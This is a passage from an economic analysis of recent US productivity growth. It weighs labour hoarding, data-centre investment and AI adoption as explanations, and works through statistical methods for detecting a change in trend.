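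The level of adjusted TFP growth is much less certain than the comparison over time. The estimate rose from Li's 0.7 percent in September to 1.16 percent at the end of November. Revisions probably explain most of the change, because an extra quarter of data could have moved the average that far only if adjusted TFP had grown at an annualised rate of about 7 percent in that quarter. The quarterly figures are noisier still. In the August 2026 version, adjusted TFP grew at annualised rates of 2.4 and 0.3 percent in the second half of 2025, then fell at rates of 2.1 and 2.2 percent in the first half of 2026. The efficiency of American businesses is unlikely to have fallen that much in six months. An average over several years is more informative, and in both versions technology accounts for only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points of the acceleration.

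### The case for labour hoarding

In July 2026 Philip Luck, director of the economics programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that the apparent US boom was mostly a routine labour-market adjustment. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares productivity growth of 2.4 percent a year since 2022 with 1.3 percent in 2013–19. Labour input growth slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year between the two periods, while output growth hardly changed. Capital growth also slowed, which Luck finds hard to reconcile with heavy investment in labour-saving technology.

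Luck's explanation is labour hoarding. He argues that many firms kept too many workers through 2020 and 2021 and have been reducing the surplus since. A warehouse that needs 90 people might employ 100 because its managers expect orders to recover. If orders then grow by 11 percent, the same 100 people can handle them. Output per hour rises by 11 percent without any new technology, and the gains stop once everyone is busy.

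Luck contrasts this with the computer boom. Between 1995 and 2000 output grew by about 5 percent a year, well above its usual 3 percent, and productivity rose with it. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, productivity rose because firms cut hours faster than output fell, and he thinks the recent figures look more like those from 2009. He also rejects a comparison with the early years of the personal computer, from 1987 to 1995, when productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year and hours were still rising.

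Luck cites Fernald's series as independent support. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, adjusted TFP grew 0.07 percent, while output per hour grew about 2.5 percent.

Luck's most original evidence comes from comparing industries. He tested six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries' growth in hours slowed most after 2022, or where productivity accelerated up to 2024, the last year of his industry productivity data. A measure of how many surplus workers an industry had kept was a statistically significant predictor of the slowdown in hours. That relationship remained strong when he included each AI measure in the same regression, and the AI measures still predicted nothing.

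Luck claims only to rule out AI effects large enough to move whole industries by 2024, and accepts that AI may be having effects inside firms that do not show up in industry data. He also estimates that federal borrowing over ten years would be $2.2 trillion higher than forecast if the labour-driven gains disappeared. The Congressional Budget Office's rule of thumb is that losing 0.1 points of annual productivity growth adds about $300 billion to borrowing over ten years, so Luck's figure corresponds to a loss of about 0.7 points a year. The agency has added only about 0.1 points to its growth forecast for AI, so borrowing would rise by closer to $300 billion if only the AI gains failed to appear.

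### How well hoarding explains the rise

Growth accounts already allow for a slowdown in hours, so the slowdown does not raise TFP by itself. With labour's share of income at 0.6, a 1.3-point slowdown in labour input should reduce output growth by about 0.8 points. Output growth held up, so TFP growth had to rise. That would happen if technology had improved or if firms had never needed the missing workers. Luck's economy-wide totals fit both explanations, so his case for hoarding has to rest on the industry evidence.

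The totals also depend on the baseline. In the official accounts, output grew by an average of 2.9 percent a year in 2023–25 and hours by 0.4 percent. In 2007–19 output grew by 2.1 percent and hours by 0.6 percent, so faster output growth accounts for most of the productivity gain and slower growth in hours for the rest. Neither 2007–19 nor 2013–19 is a neutral baseline. The longer period includes a deep recession, which makes recent output growth look strong, while 2013–19 was a long recovery in which unemployed people returned to work, which makes recent growth in hours look weak. Hours rose in 2023 and 2025 and fell only slightly in 2024, although Luck writes that they are falling.

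Fernald's series is less independent evidence for Luck's argument than Luck suggests. When a firm makes fuller use of surplus workers, their effort per hour rises, and the utilisation adjustment is meant to remove that rise. The two pieces of evidence may therefore partly measure the same thing. One quarter after the 0.07 percent figure, the four-quarter rate was −0.42 percent, according to the San Francisco Fed.

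The link between hoarding and hours is the best evidence that some adjustment took place, but part of it could come from errors in the data. If a survey overstated an industry's hours in 2021, the industry would seem to have kept too many workers and then cut back, even if it had done neither. The result also concerns hours rather than productivity, and an industry that cuts hours because it is losing customers need not raise its output per hour.

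Growth in hours may have slowed for other reasons too. Li points out that unemployment has stayed close to 4.1 percent since late 2024 while job growth has declined, which suggests that fewer people were looking for work and fewer firms were hiring. Lower immigration is one likely reason. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* notes that a fall in the number of foreign-born workers would reduce hours but could raise or lower productivity.

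Hoarding can also explain only a limited amount of growth, which makes the explanation testable. In Luck's figures, recent growth is 1.1 points a year above its earlier rate, which adds up to about 4 percent from the end of 2022 to the third quarter of 2026. Hoarding could explain all of this only if firms started 2023 with roughly one hour in every 25 to spare. That is possible after a pandemic, but for each further year of growth at this pace, the initial surplus would have to have been about 1 percentage point larger.

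The data published since his study point in both directions. TFP growth in the private nonfarm sector slowed from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025, as it would if the surplus were running out. TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures released in November and reported by Targeted News Service. In 2024 it rose in 13 of 21, led by retail trade and farming, according to the Bureau's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025). In wholesale trade, hours fell 1.2 percent in 2025 while output rose 3.1 percent, according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026). A company could achieve that with better software or by making fuller use of underemployed staff.

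Labour productivity grew at an annualised rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Newsroom America reports that unit labour costs fell at a rate of 2.0 percent in the same quarter. Luck thinks firms built up their surplus of workers almost five years earlier, so such a large gain is evidence against hoarding as the whole explanation. But the gain covers only one quarter, and part of it may come from people working harder.

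Hoarding and higher utilisation together probably explain much, but not necessarily all, of the rise. Ruling out hoarding would not show that AI was responsible, because TFP growth was already 1.4 percent in 2023, when few firms used generative AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also attribute most of the pickup to causes that predate AI's spread.

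### What data centres do to the figures

AI can also affect productivity figures before anyone uses it, because building data centres adds to measured output. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, of which $25 million goes to American builders and $75 million to foreign makers of servers. Investment rises by $100 million, but GDP counts only domestic production, so statisticians subtract the $75 million of imports and GDP rises by $25 million. Total hours worked rise too, so productivity changes only if the builders produce more or less per hour than the average worker.

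In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main forecasting model to estimate how American spending on data centres and their computers and communications equipment affects the whole economy. This spending has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. He simulates the part above its 2015–22 trend. This excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumes that 75 percent of it goes on imports, with an import share of about 90 percent for computers and 10 percent for construction.

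In the simulation, the buildout alone raises GDP by about 0.3 percent and lowers unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, brings the effects to 0.6 percent and 0.3 points. The Federal Reserve responds in the model by raising interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. Furman calls this "just one model" and notes that trade data suggest an even higher import share, which would make the effect smaller.

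If output rises by 0.3 percent and employment by about 0.1 percent, output per worker rises by 0.2 percent, or about 0.1 percentage points a year over a little more than two years. Output per hour would rise by less if people also worked longer. Construction therefore explains very little of a productivity acceleration of about one percentage point, most of which began before the buildout.

The larger effect on productivity comes later, once the equipment is running. Imports limit the effect on GDP during construction but not the capital deepening afterwards, because a server made in Taiwan and installed in Virginia is part of the American capital stock. If above-trend spending rose steadily to 1.3 percent of GDP, it would total about 1.5 percent of one year's GDP. If owners need 35 cents a year for each dollar of equipment to cover depreciation and a normal return, the new data centres would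 have to produce output worth about 0.5 percent of GDP a year. Spread over the same period, that would add about 0.2 points a year to growth in output per hour.

Growth accountants would record this as capital deepening, even though AI prompted the investment. If companies using the data centres gained more than they paid for the service, the extra gain would appear as TFP in their own industries. If the data centres stood idle, capital would still rise but output would not, so measured TFP would fall.

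Total capital growth has not jumped, partly because other investment has weakened. Furman calculates that private investment in anything other than computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Spending on new factories fell by 22 percent over the past year after adjusting for construction costs. The Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?* finds that almost all the growth in manufacturing capacity has been in computers, communications equipment and chips, which make up about 3 percent of manufacturing output.

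### The pattern each cause leaves

These causes affect output, hours, capital and TFP differently. The table describes each one acting alone, compared with what would otherwise have happened.

| Cause | Output | Hours | Capital | TFP | TFP adjusted for utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better technology | Grows faster | Little change, or slower growth if machines replace workers | Grows faster after a delay | Grows faster | Grows faster |
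| More investment, same technology | Grows faster for a time | Little change | Grows faster | Little change | Little change |
| Harder use of staff and machines | Grows faster for a time | Grow more slowly than output, with longer weeks | Little change | Grows faster, then stops | Little change |
| Running down hoarded labour | Little change | Grow more slowly or fall | Little change | Grows faster until the surplus is gone | Little change, if the adjustment detects the extra effort |
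| Building data centres | Slightly higher | Slightly higher | Rises as equipment enters service | Little change | Little change |
| Using data centres | Higher | Little change | Higher | Higher if users gain more than they pay, lower if capacity stands idle | The same as unadjusted TFP |
| Missing a growing share of hours | Little change | Seem to grow more slowly | Little change | Seems to grow faster | Seems to grow faster |

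Technology that replaces workers is the hardest cause to distinguish from hoarding, because both can leave hours flat while output grows. Hiring would help to separate them, since a firm with no surplus staff and no new technology has to hire when its orders grow. If hours began to grow by 1 percent a year again and productivity growth fell back to about 1.5 percent, Luck's explanation would look much stronger. If hours picked up but productivity kept growing by well over 2 percent, hoarding could not be the reason. If hours stayed flat for several more years while output kept rising, hoarding could explain it only if firms had started with an implausibly large surplus of staff, so technology or miscounted hours would become more likely explanations.

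## Testing whether the trend has changed

All of these explanations assume a lasting rise in productivity growth. But growth varies so much from quarter to quarter that it can be high for a few years by chance, without any change in the trend. Statistical tests can help distinguish a change in trend from chance variation, but they need years of data to detect a rise as small as the recent one.

### How long noise can hide a change

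The standard deviation, σ, measures how far quarterly growth typically falls from its average. If quarters are independent of one another, the average of n quarters typically misses the true trend by σ/√n, known as its standard error. Statisticians usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. If the trend rises by Δ, the expected gap reaches that size when Δ = 2σ/√n, so the number of quarters needed is

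n = (2σ / Δ)²

Halving the size of a rise quadruples the time needed to confirm it. With σ at 3 percentage points, in annualised terms, a rise of 1 point takes 36 quarters, or nine years, to confirm. A rise of 1.5 points takes 16 quarters, and a rise of 5 points takes 2.

The right value of σ has changed over time. *Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2003) puts it at 4.2 points in 1948–73, 3.0 points in 1974–95 and 2.5 points in the years after that. In the 11 quarters since the start of 2024, σ was only 1.6 points and growth averaged 2.6 percent. Both figures use the Bureau of Labor Statistics data from November, with the 4.9 percent growth that Reuters reported in December for the latest quarter. But 11 quarters without a recession are a poor sample. The true σ could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.8 points, so 2.5 is a safer guess than 1.6.

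| Rise in trend growth (points) | Quarters needed if σ = 1.6 | If σ = 2.5 | If σ = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (from 1.5% to the post-war average) | 21 | 52 | 74 |
| 1.0 | 11 | 25 | 36 |
| 1.5 (about the size of the IT boom) | 5 | 12 | 16 |
| 2.0 (from 1.5% to the 3.5% threshold) | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 5.0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Average growth since the start of 2024 is 1.1 percentage points above the 1.5 percent baseline. That gap is statistically significant by the usual test if σ is 1.6, which makes it 2.2 standard errors, but not if σ is 2.5, which makes it 1.4.

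Even these waiting times are optimistic. After n quarters the expected gap is exactly two standard errors, so the actual gap will fall short of that about half the time. An 80 percent chance of passing the test requires waiting roughly twice as long.

Correlation between quarters can raise or lower the number of quarters needed, n. Productivity growth usually falls at the start of a recession and picks up in the recovery, so good quarters tend to come in runs, and each one adds less new information. If the correlation between neighbouring quarters is ρ and fades steadily after that, multiply n by about (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.2 would raise 25 quarters to 38. Measurement errors reduce n, because overestimating output in one quarter raises measured growth in that quarter and lowers it in the next. Since 2024 the correlation has been about −0.1, too close to zero to matter in such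 a short sample.

An uncertain baseline does more damage. The 1.5 percent rate for 2007–19 is itself an average of only 48 noisy quarters. If σ was 2.5 in those years too, the baseline has a standard error of 0.36 points. When the baseline comes from m quarters, the number of new quarters needed becomes

n × m / (m − n)

For a rise of 1 point, this increases the new data needed from 25 quarters to 53, or about 13 years. For a rise of 0.7 points, n is larger than m, and no amount of new data would be enough. An economy could return permanently to its post-war average growth rate, and nobody could prove from these two averages alone that its trend had changed.

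### Searching for the date of a break

The calculation also assumes that the analyst chose the starting date before looking at the data. Someone who notices a fast stretch and starts measuring at its beginning will find high average growth even when the trend hasn't changed. Structural-break tests correct for this. They compare average growth before and after every possible date and keep the date with the largest difference. Because the largest of many chance differences is bigger than a typical one, it has to reach about three standard errors instead of two. Detecting a change of the same size therefore takes more than twice as many quarters.

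The usual version of the test also does not look for breaks in the first and last 15 percent of the data, where one of the two averages would cover too short a period. For American productivity since 1947, this rules out the last 12 years, so the test could not detect a break in 2023 however large it was. Starting the data in 2008 shortens the excluded period to 11 quarters but leaves less history for comparison. Break tests are therefore good at dating old changes, such as the slowdown of the early 1970s, but nearly useless for recent ones. Kahn and Rich add that these tests do not estimate how long a new growth rate is likely to last.

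### A model with two growth rates

A regime-switching model detects a change in trend faster because it assumes much more. It treats the economy as always in one of two states, high growth or low growth, and updates the probability of each with every new quarter of data. In the Cleveland Fed model, the two growth rates are 1.3 and 3.0 percent, so an analyst only has to work out which fits better, not estimate a new trend.

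A simplified version with productivity data alone shows how the updating works. Suppose that in the second quarter of 2026 the probability of high growth was 46 percent. Before looking at the next quarter's figure, the analyst allows for the chance that the economy has switched states. In Kahn and Rich's original estimates, high growth continues from one quarter to the next with a probability of 0.989, and low growth with a probability of 0.984. The probability of high growth in the third quarter is therefore

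0.46 × 0.989 + 0.54 × 0.016 = 0.464

Growth then comes in at 4.9 percent. That is 1.9 points above the high rate and 3.6 points above the low one. If the noise follows a normal distribution with σ at 2.5, growth of 4.9 percent is

exp[(3.6² − 1.9²) / (2 × 2.5²)] = 2.11

times as likely in the high state as in the low one. Multiplying the odds of high growth by this number gives

(0.464 / 0.536) × 2.11 = 1.83

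and odds of 1.83 to 1 are a probability of 65 percent. With the first published figure of 3.6 percent, the answer would have been 56 percent, so a single data revision was worth nine points of probability. The assumed noise matters even more. If σ were 1.6, the same quarter would have raised the probability to 84 percent.

Growth above 2.15 percent, halfway between the two rates, raises the model's probability of high growth, and growth below it lowers the probability. The 2.2 percent average since the end of 2019 is therefore almost no evidence either way.

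The transition probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. They imply that a spell of high growth lasts 23 years on average (1 / 0.011 ≈ 91 quarters) and a spell of low growth 16 years. But Kahn and Rich estimated them from a post-war record with only two switches, and the boom that began in about 1997 lasted eight years.

### Wages and consumption as extra evidence

With productivity data alone, the simplified model is slow to detect a shift to high growth. If growth were exactly 3.0 percent every quarter, a probability of high growth that started at 5 percent would take 10 quarters to pass 50 percent and 20 quarters to pass 90 percent. Kahn and Rich found a similar delay with actual data. When they used only productivity and a measure of the business cycle, the probability of high growth was still about 50 percent in 2002, some six years into the computer boom.

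They addressed this problem by adding data on real hourly pay and consumption per hour worked. In the standard growth model, a lasting change in productivity growth eventually changes the growth of both by the same amount. Each series has its own short-lived swings, so a change that appears in all three is less likely to be noise. With the extra series, the probability in 2002 was 97 percent.

The larger model would also have detected the boom fairly early. With data to the end of 1998, it puts the probability of high growth at 69 percent, and with one more quarter the probability passes 90 percent. This test was somewhat too easy, because Kahn and Rich used revised figures that nobody had at the time. In the 2025 Cleveland Fed study, they and Alexander Cline repeated it with the figures that were available each August. The probability of high growth rose distinctly in 1998, and by 1999 it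 was almost the same as that calculated with hindsight. After growth slowed in 2005, the model again took about two years to detect the change.

A model that responds this quickly also gives false alarms. In the original model, the probability of high growth reached 72 percent in 1977, 82 percent in 1986 and 67 percent in 1992. With hindsight, Kahn and Rich put all three at 10 percent or less. The version without pay and consumption gave fewer false alarms, so they compared the two models' forecasts to check whether the larger one was reacting to noise. The larger model's typical error was slightly smaller, at 2.97 points against 3.02 for growth one quarter ahead.

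AI could weaken the evidence from pay, because pay keeps up with productivity only while labour's share of income is stable. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, real hourly pay rose by 1.0 percent, less than half as fast as productivity. If AI raised output per hour but most of the gain went to the owners of capital, slow pay growth would wrongly suggest that there was no boom. Consumption can also mislead, because it can follow share prices up or down while productivity grows steadily.

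### What the two Federal Reserve models show

Cline, Kahn and Rich estimated a 41 percent probability of high growth, using data to the third quarter of 2024. Three months earlier, their model had shown the economy in a low-growth state. The change came mostly from revisions to past data. Statisticians had raised their estimates of annual growth since 2019 by 0.21 percentage points for productivity, 0.28 for consumption per hour and 0.35 for real pay. The consumption and pay revisions may therefore have changed the result more than the productivity revision did.

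Kahn recalculates the probability after every productivity release, and eight more quarters of data have arrived since. Starting from 41 percent, the simplified model puts the probability at 28 percent in early 2025, 58 percent that autumn, 46 percent by mid-2026 and 65 percent after the latest quarter. These estimates are only a rough guide to the effect of the new productivity figures, because the model leaves out pay and consumption. The large swings are also a reason not to read much into any one estimate.

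In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (San Francisco Fed, 2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster ran a similar model on data to the end of 2025. They found a 57 percent probability of high growth using output per hour in the business sector, but only 21 percent using total factor productivity adjusted for utilisation. Heavy investment could explain the difference.

Abdelrahman and Foerster then asked what their model would have shown early in the computer boom. With all the data now available, both measures clearly indicate high growth in the late 1990s, but the evidence was much less clear when they cut the data off at 1997. Both probabilities of high growth were rising then, and output per hour gave the stronger signal, as it does now. They take this as a reason for "cautious optimism".

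The comparison shows that a low TFP reading is compatible with the early stages of a boom. It is weaker evidence that a boom has begun, because Abdelrahman and Foerster reran the model only for a period they knew had ended in one. To interpret the 57 percent reading, one would also need to know how often similar readings were not followed by a boom. Kahn and Rich's three false alarms all exceeded 57 percent. Their model uses different data, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that readings a little above one half are common when little has changed.

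### Smoothing filters and the end of the data

Filters don't assume a fixed set of growth rates. The Hodrick–Prescott filter, one of the most widely used, draws a smooth line through the data by choosing the trend values τ that minimise

sum of (growth − τ)² + λ × sum of (change in the slope of τ)²

The first part of the filter keeps the trend close to the data, and the second penalises bends. A larger λ produces a straighter trend. With this filter, The Productivity Institute estimated that trend growth had reached 2.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026, the fastest since the boom of 1997–2005.

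The estimate is least reliable at the end of the series, where people most want to use it. In the middle, a brief burst of growth hardly moves the trend because the filter also uses the years on both sides. At the end, there are no later years to offset the burst, so the trend moves towards the most recent figures. Growth over the previous year was 2.9 percent when the institute made its estimate. It has since slowed to 2.4 percent, so the same calculation today could easily give a lower trend for early 2026. The filter also gives no probability that the trend has changed, and its estimate will rise whether the cause is a recovery, a fluke or a technological boom.

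Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, measured how much hindsight improves estimates of the trend. They collected more than 400 successive versions of the official productivity series, going back to 1968, and built a filter that allows for later revisions. Even after statisticians have published every revision to a year's figure, about two thirds of the original uncertainty about that year's trend, measured as a variance, remains. Another dozen years of data reduce it to about a quarter. Better statistics would therefore help somewhat, but reducing the uncertainty mostly requires waiting for more years of data.

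In their results, estimates made at the time tend to pick up a change of trend a few years late, and they sometimes show false changes around recessions. The estimates change little after five years. Official forecasters can take even longer to settle on an estimate. The Congressional Budget Office first put trend TFP growth in 2010 at 1.2 percent, later cut it to 0.6 percent, and in 2021 raised it to about 3 percent. The official figure for actual TFP growth in 2010 stayed close to 3 percent throughout, but the agency changed its judgement of how much of that growth was recovery from the recession.

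### Why slow recognition can be reasonable

John Williams, president of the New York Fed, argues in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (2026) that experts are slow to recognise a new trend because the data justify caution. He points out that productivity growth over four quarters has ranged from −2 to 7 percent around an average of just over 2 percent, while the trend has moved only between about 1.5 and 3 percent.

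His evidence comes from a Kalman filter, which revises the estimated trend a little after each new figure:

new trend = old trend + K × (latest growth − old trend)

The gain, K, is small when the data are noisy. If growth jumps from 1.5 to 3.0 percent and stays there, an illustrative gain of 0.05 a quarter raises the estimated trend to only 2.0 percent after two years and 2.5 percent after five.

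Williams finds that a filter of this kind closely tracks what forecasters believed at the time. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of trend growth only gradually during most of the 1970s, then cut it sharply in 1979, six years after the slowdown began. Private forecasters were also several years late to recognise changes in the trend in the 1990s and 2000s. Williams and his colleagues built the model more than 20 years ago, so its fit with later forecasts is an out-of-sample test.

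This shows that forecasters behaved as if they relied mostly on past productivity, but they may have been able to do better. Greenspan used profits, pay and prices to reach the right conclusion in 1996 or 1997, at least a year before the Kahn–Rich model would have passed 90 percent. But he is only one case, and economists who were right are easier to remember than those who saw booms in the false alarms of 1977, 1986 and 1992.

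Slow recognition also changes what a boom looks like. In Williams's simulations, if everyone knew at once that productivity growth had risen for good, households would feel richer, consume more and work less, and investment would fall sharply. If people learn gradually, they at first treat the gain as a one-off. Consumption and investment then both grow faster, and lower costs hold down inflation for some time. The gradual case is closer to what happened in the 1990s.

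Consumption is also harder to use as an extra signal, because households that have not yet noticed a productivity boom will not spend as though it were permanent. Some of the evidence from consumption therefore arrives only once people have begun to believe in the boom.

### Growth faster than anything on record

The two-state model is quick because it allows only two growth rates, both taken from the past. That is a serious limitation if AI raises growth above both. If productivity grew by 5 percent a year from now on, the simplified model would raise the probability of high growth from 65 percent to about 97 percent after a year. Yet its estimate of trend growth, an average of the two rates weighted by their probabilities, could never exceed 3.0 percent. A long run of 3 percent growth would eventually produce nearly the same result, so the model can't distinguish a repeat of the computer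 boom from growth well above the 3.5 percent threshold for a transformational shock.

An analyst can add a third state with 5 percent growth, but the post-war record can't be used to estimate the probability of switching to it. The analyst has to assume that probability, and the result depends heavily on the choice. If the third state starts with one chance in a hundred against the 3.0 percent state, the two become equally likely after 15 quarters of 5 percent growth, compared with 7 quarters if it starts with one chance in ten. People who start with different views about AI could therefore disagree for years while looking at the same data.

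A filter sets no upper limit on the estimated trend, but the estimate adjusts slowly. With a gain of 0.05, two years of 5 percent growth would raise it only from 1.5 percent to 2.7 percent.

A simple check on the two-state model works better. If the model's high state described the economy correctly, growth would fall below 3.0 percent about as often as above it. With σ at 2.5, an average of 5 percent over eight quarters would be 2.3 standard errors above 3.0 percent, which would be good evidence that the economy had left the historical range. The check uses the detection-time formula with a baseline of 3.0 percent instead of 1.5 percent.

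Detecting a very large change hardly requires a model. Growth of 15 percent, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, would be more than five standard deviations above the baseline in a single quarter. But the 2020 spike was misleading, so it would still be wise to wait another quarter and check what had happened to hours worked.

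## Tracing the gain to AI

Even if every statistical test agreed that trend growth had risen, AI would be only one of several possible causes. The tests rely on productivity figures, sometimes with pay and consumption added, and none of these data show who uses AI. Syverson, in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, points to a rival explanation: Americans changed jobs and started businesses unusually often during the pandemic, and the timing fits the start of the acceleration. Conversely, fading gains from older technology could hide a contribution from AI.

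Evidence that AI caused the gain has to come from patterns that other causes would be unlikely to produce. Growth should pick up after people start using AI, especially in the industries that use it most, and the gains that firms and workers report should be large enough to add up to the national figure.

### Whether growth rose after AI arrived

Syverson dates the faster growth from mid-2022, after the swings of the pandemic had unwound. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November that year, so generative AI cannot have started the acceleration. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board also conclude that the pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and they judge its effect on national productivity to be small so far.

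Few companies used AI of any kind when growth rose. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, combined several Census Bureau surveys and found that 5.2 percent of companies used or tested AI in 2022, and 4.4 percent in 2023. These numbers are rough because the questions changed from survey to survey and a quarter of companies in 2022 did not know whether they used it.

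AI use has since spread, but estimates vary widely. Carollo and colleagues cite a Census survey in which about 20 percent of firms use AI and other surveys in which 58 to 78 percent do, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ. They attribute the differences to how the surveys word their questions, choose firms and weight responses. A survey that weights every firm equally mostly reflects small firms, which use AI less than large ones.

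Productivity depends more on how intensively people use AI than on how many use it, and intensive use is much less common. More than 40 percent of American workers used AI at work by early 2026, but only about 10 percent used it every day. Firms tend to confine AI to a few functions, such as IT, marketing and finance, and use it relatively little in research and development.

The slowdown in productivity growth from 2024 to 2025 also counts against crediting AI with most of the gain, because AI use was rising at the time. But timing can only rule out AI as the initial cause. Syverson thinks AI may have begun to contribute since then, and that this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts. Carollo and colleagues also did most of their analysis by June 2026, before the September revision to GDP and the strong third quarter. In November Furman wrote that he believed AI was starting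 to raise productivity slightly, though he called the signs "debatable and not large".

Carollo and colleagues focus on generative AI, so their dating is not evidence against a contribution from earlier forms of AI. For example, a retailer that has used machine learning to forecast demand since 2018 could have contributed to the acceleration from the beginning.

### Whether the heaviest users grew fastest

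Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, a study for the Kansas City Fed, matched quarterly productivity data for each industry with the share of its firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI. Industries with more AI users did grow faster between late 2023 and mid-2025. The fitted line is

productivity growth = 0.80 + 0.20 × percentage of firms using AI

so an industry in which 20 percent of firms used AI typically grew 2 points a year faster than one in which 10 percent did. AI use accounted for 19 percent of the variation in growth between industries.

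That slope is too steep to be the effect of AI alone. About 7 percent of firms used AI on average over those quarters, judging by the Census figures for 2023 and mid-2025. Multiplying that share by the slope of 0.20 would attribute 1.4 points of annual growth to AI, more than the entire 1.3-point national pickup that Çakır Melek and Miller measure. Some of the industries that adopted AI early must have been growing fast for other reasons. Çakır Melek and Miller warn that causality could run either way, since a thriving firm can more easily afford to experiment.

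They then asked whether AI use could explain which industries had produced the national pickup. An industry's contribution is its productivity growth multiplied by its share of the economy. They compared contributions since the third quarter of 2022 with those of the 2010s. The link almost vanished, and AI use accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in how contributions had changed. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although fewer manufacturers used AI.

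A small group of industries produced most of the gain. Retail, information, professional and technical services, and real estate contributed most in both periods, and their contributions nearly doubled on average. When Çakır Melek and Miller added up industries' contributions, starting with the weakest, the total stayed below zero until they had covered 64 percent of the economy. The remaining 36 percent therefore produced all the net growth of 2.5 percent a year, which implies that productivity there grew by about 7 percent a year.

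This could reflect the early spread of a new technology. It could also result partly from comparing periods of different lengths, since the recent period covers 12 quarters and the earlier one 40. Averages over 12 quarters are nearly twice as noisy as averages over 40, which pushes some industries far up the ranking and others far down even if nothing has changed.

Highfill and Samuels, economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, used a difference-in-differences method. They took the quarter of sectors with the highest AI use in 2022 and compared the change in those sectors' growth after 2021 with the change in all other sectors. This comparison removes the effect of any event that affected both groups equally.

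| Average growth (% a year) | 1998–2021 | 2022–23 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, AI-intensive industries | 2.9 | 3.0 | +0.1 |
| Output per hour, other industries | 1.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.7 | 2.0 | +1.3 |
| TFP, other industries | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

The estimated effect of being AI-intensive is the gap between the two changes, 1.3 points a year for output per hour and 2.1 points for TFP. But output per hour in the AI-intensive industries grew hardly any faster than before. Nearly all of the 1.3 points comes from a collapse in growth in other industries, which low AI use is unlikely to have caused in 2022. Rising interest rates and the return of customers to restaurants and hotels are more likely causes, and they would have affected builders, hotels and software companies differently.

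The result also depends on the year used to measure AI use. When Highfill and Samuels ranked sectors by their use in 2018 instead of 2022, the estimates fell to 0.55 points for output per hour and 0.9 for TFP, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The top groups in the two rankings differ by only one sector, with finance in the 2018 group and education in the 2022 group. An effect that shrinks by more than half when one sector replaces another is weak evidence about AI, and Highfill and Samuels describe their findings as preliminary.

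Syverson compared 2019–25 with 2007–19 and again found a positive link with AI use that could be due to chance. Retail weakens the link most, because its productivity accelerated sharply while few retailers used AI. Without retail the correlation more than doubles, though Syverson admits that dropping a sector that doesn't fit the pattern puts him on "thin statistical ice". *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), sorted sectors into high, medium and low exposure to AI. The highly exposed sectors had faster growth, but this was already true before generative AI. In regressions for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Philip Luck found no link up to 2024.

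The information sector, which includes software publishing and data processing, is the most promising case. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared. Some of that growth may come from selling AI rather than using it, because AI developers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. That part would still be a gain from AI, but it could not spread to hospitals or builders. In a sector that makes up 5 percent of the economy, productivity growth would have to rise by 10 percentage points to add half a point to the national rate.

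Comparisons between industries would show no effect if AI helped every industry equally, for example by speeding up the paperwork they all have.

### What executives report

Researchers can also survey firms and ask managers to separate the effect of AI from other causes. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American finance executives between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, the executives said that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8 percent in 2025.

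The executives also estimated how much AI had changed their firm's revenue and number of employees. An executive who credits AI with 1 percent more revenue and half a percent fewer staff is in effect reporting a productivity gain of 1.5 percent. Calculated this way, the average gain for 2025 was 0.6 percent, a third of what the same executives had reported directly. It was about 0.8 percent in finance and 0.4 percent in manufacturing and construction. More than half of the firms had no gain by this measure.

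Baslandze and colleagues suggest that revenue lags behind improvements in the work. In each sector, the gain executives reported for 2025 roughly matches the revenue-based gain they expected for 2026. But the 2026 figure is a forecast, so the match could also mean that executives were optimistic about both years. Executives expected a revenue-based gain of 1.8 percent in 2026. National productivity grew by 2.4 percent over the latest four quarters, so if they were right, everything other than AI contributed only about 0.6 points.

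The gains were largest at firms that had invested in AI to develop new products or reach more customers. Some of those customers presumably came from competitors, whose lost revenue would make the national gain smaller than the average gain reported in the survey.

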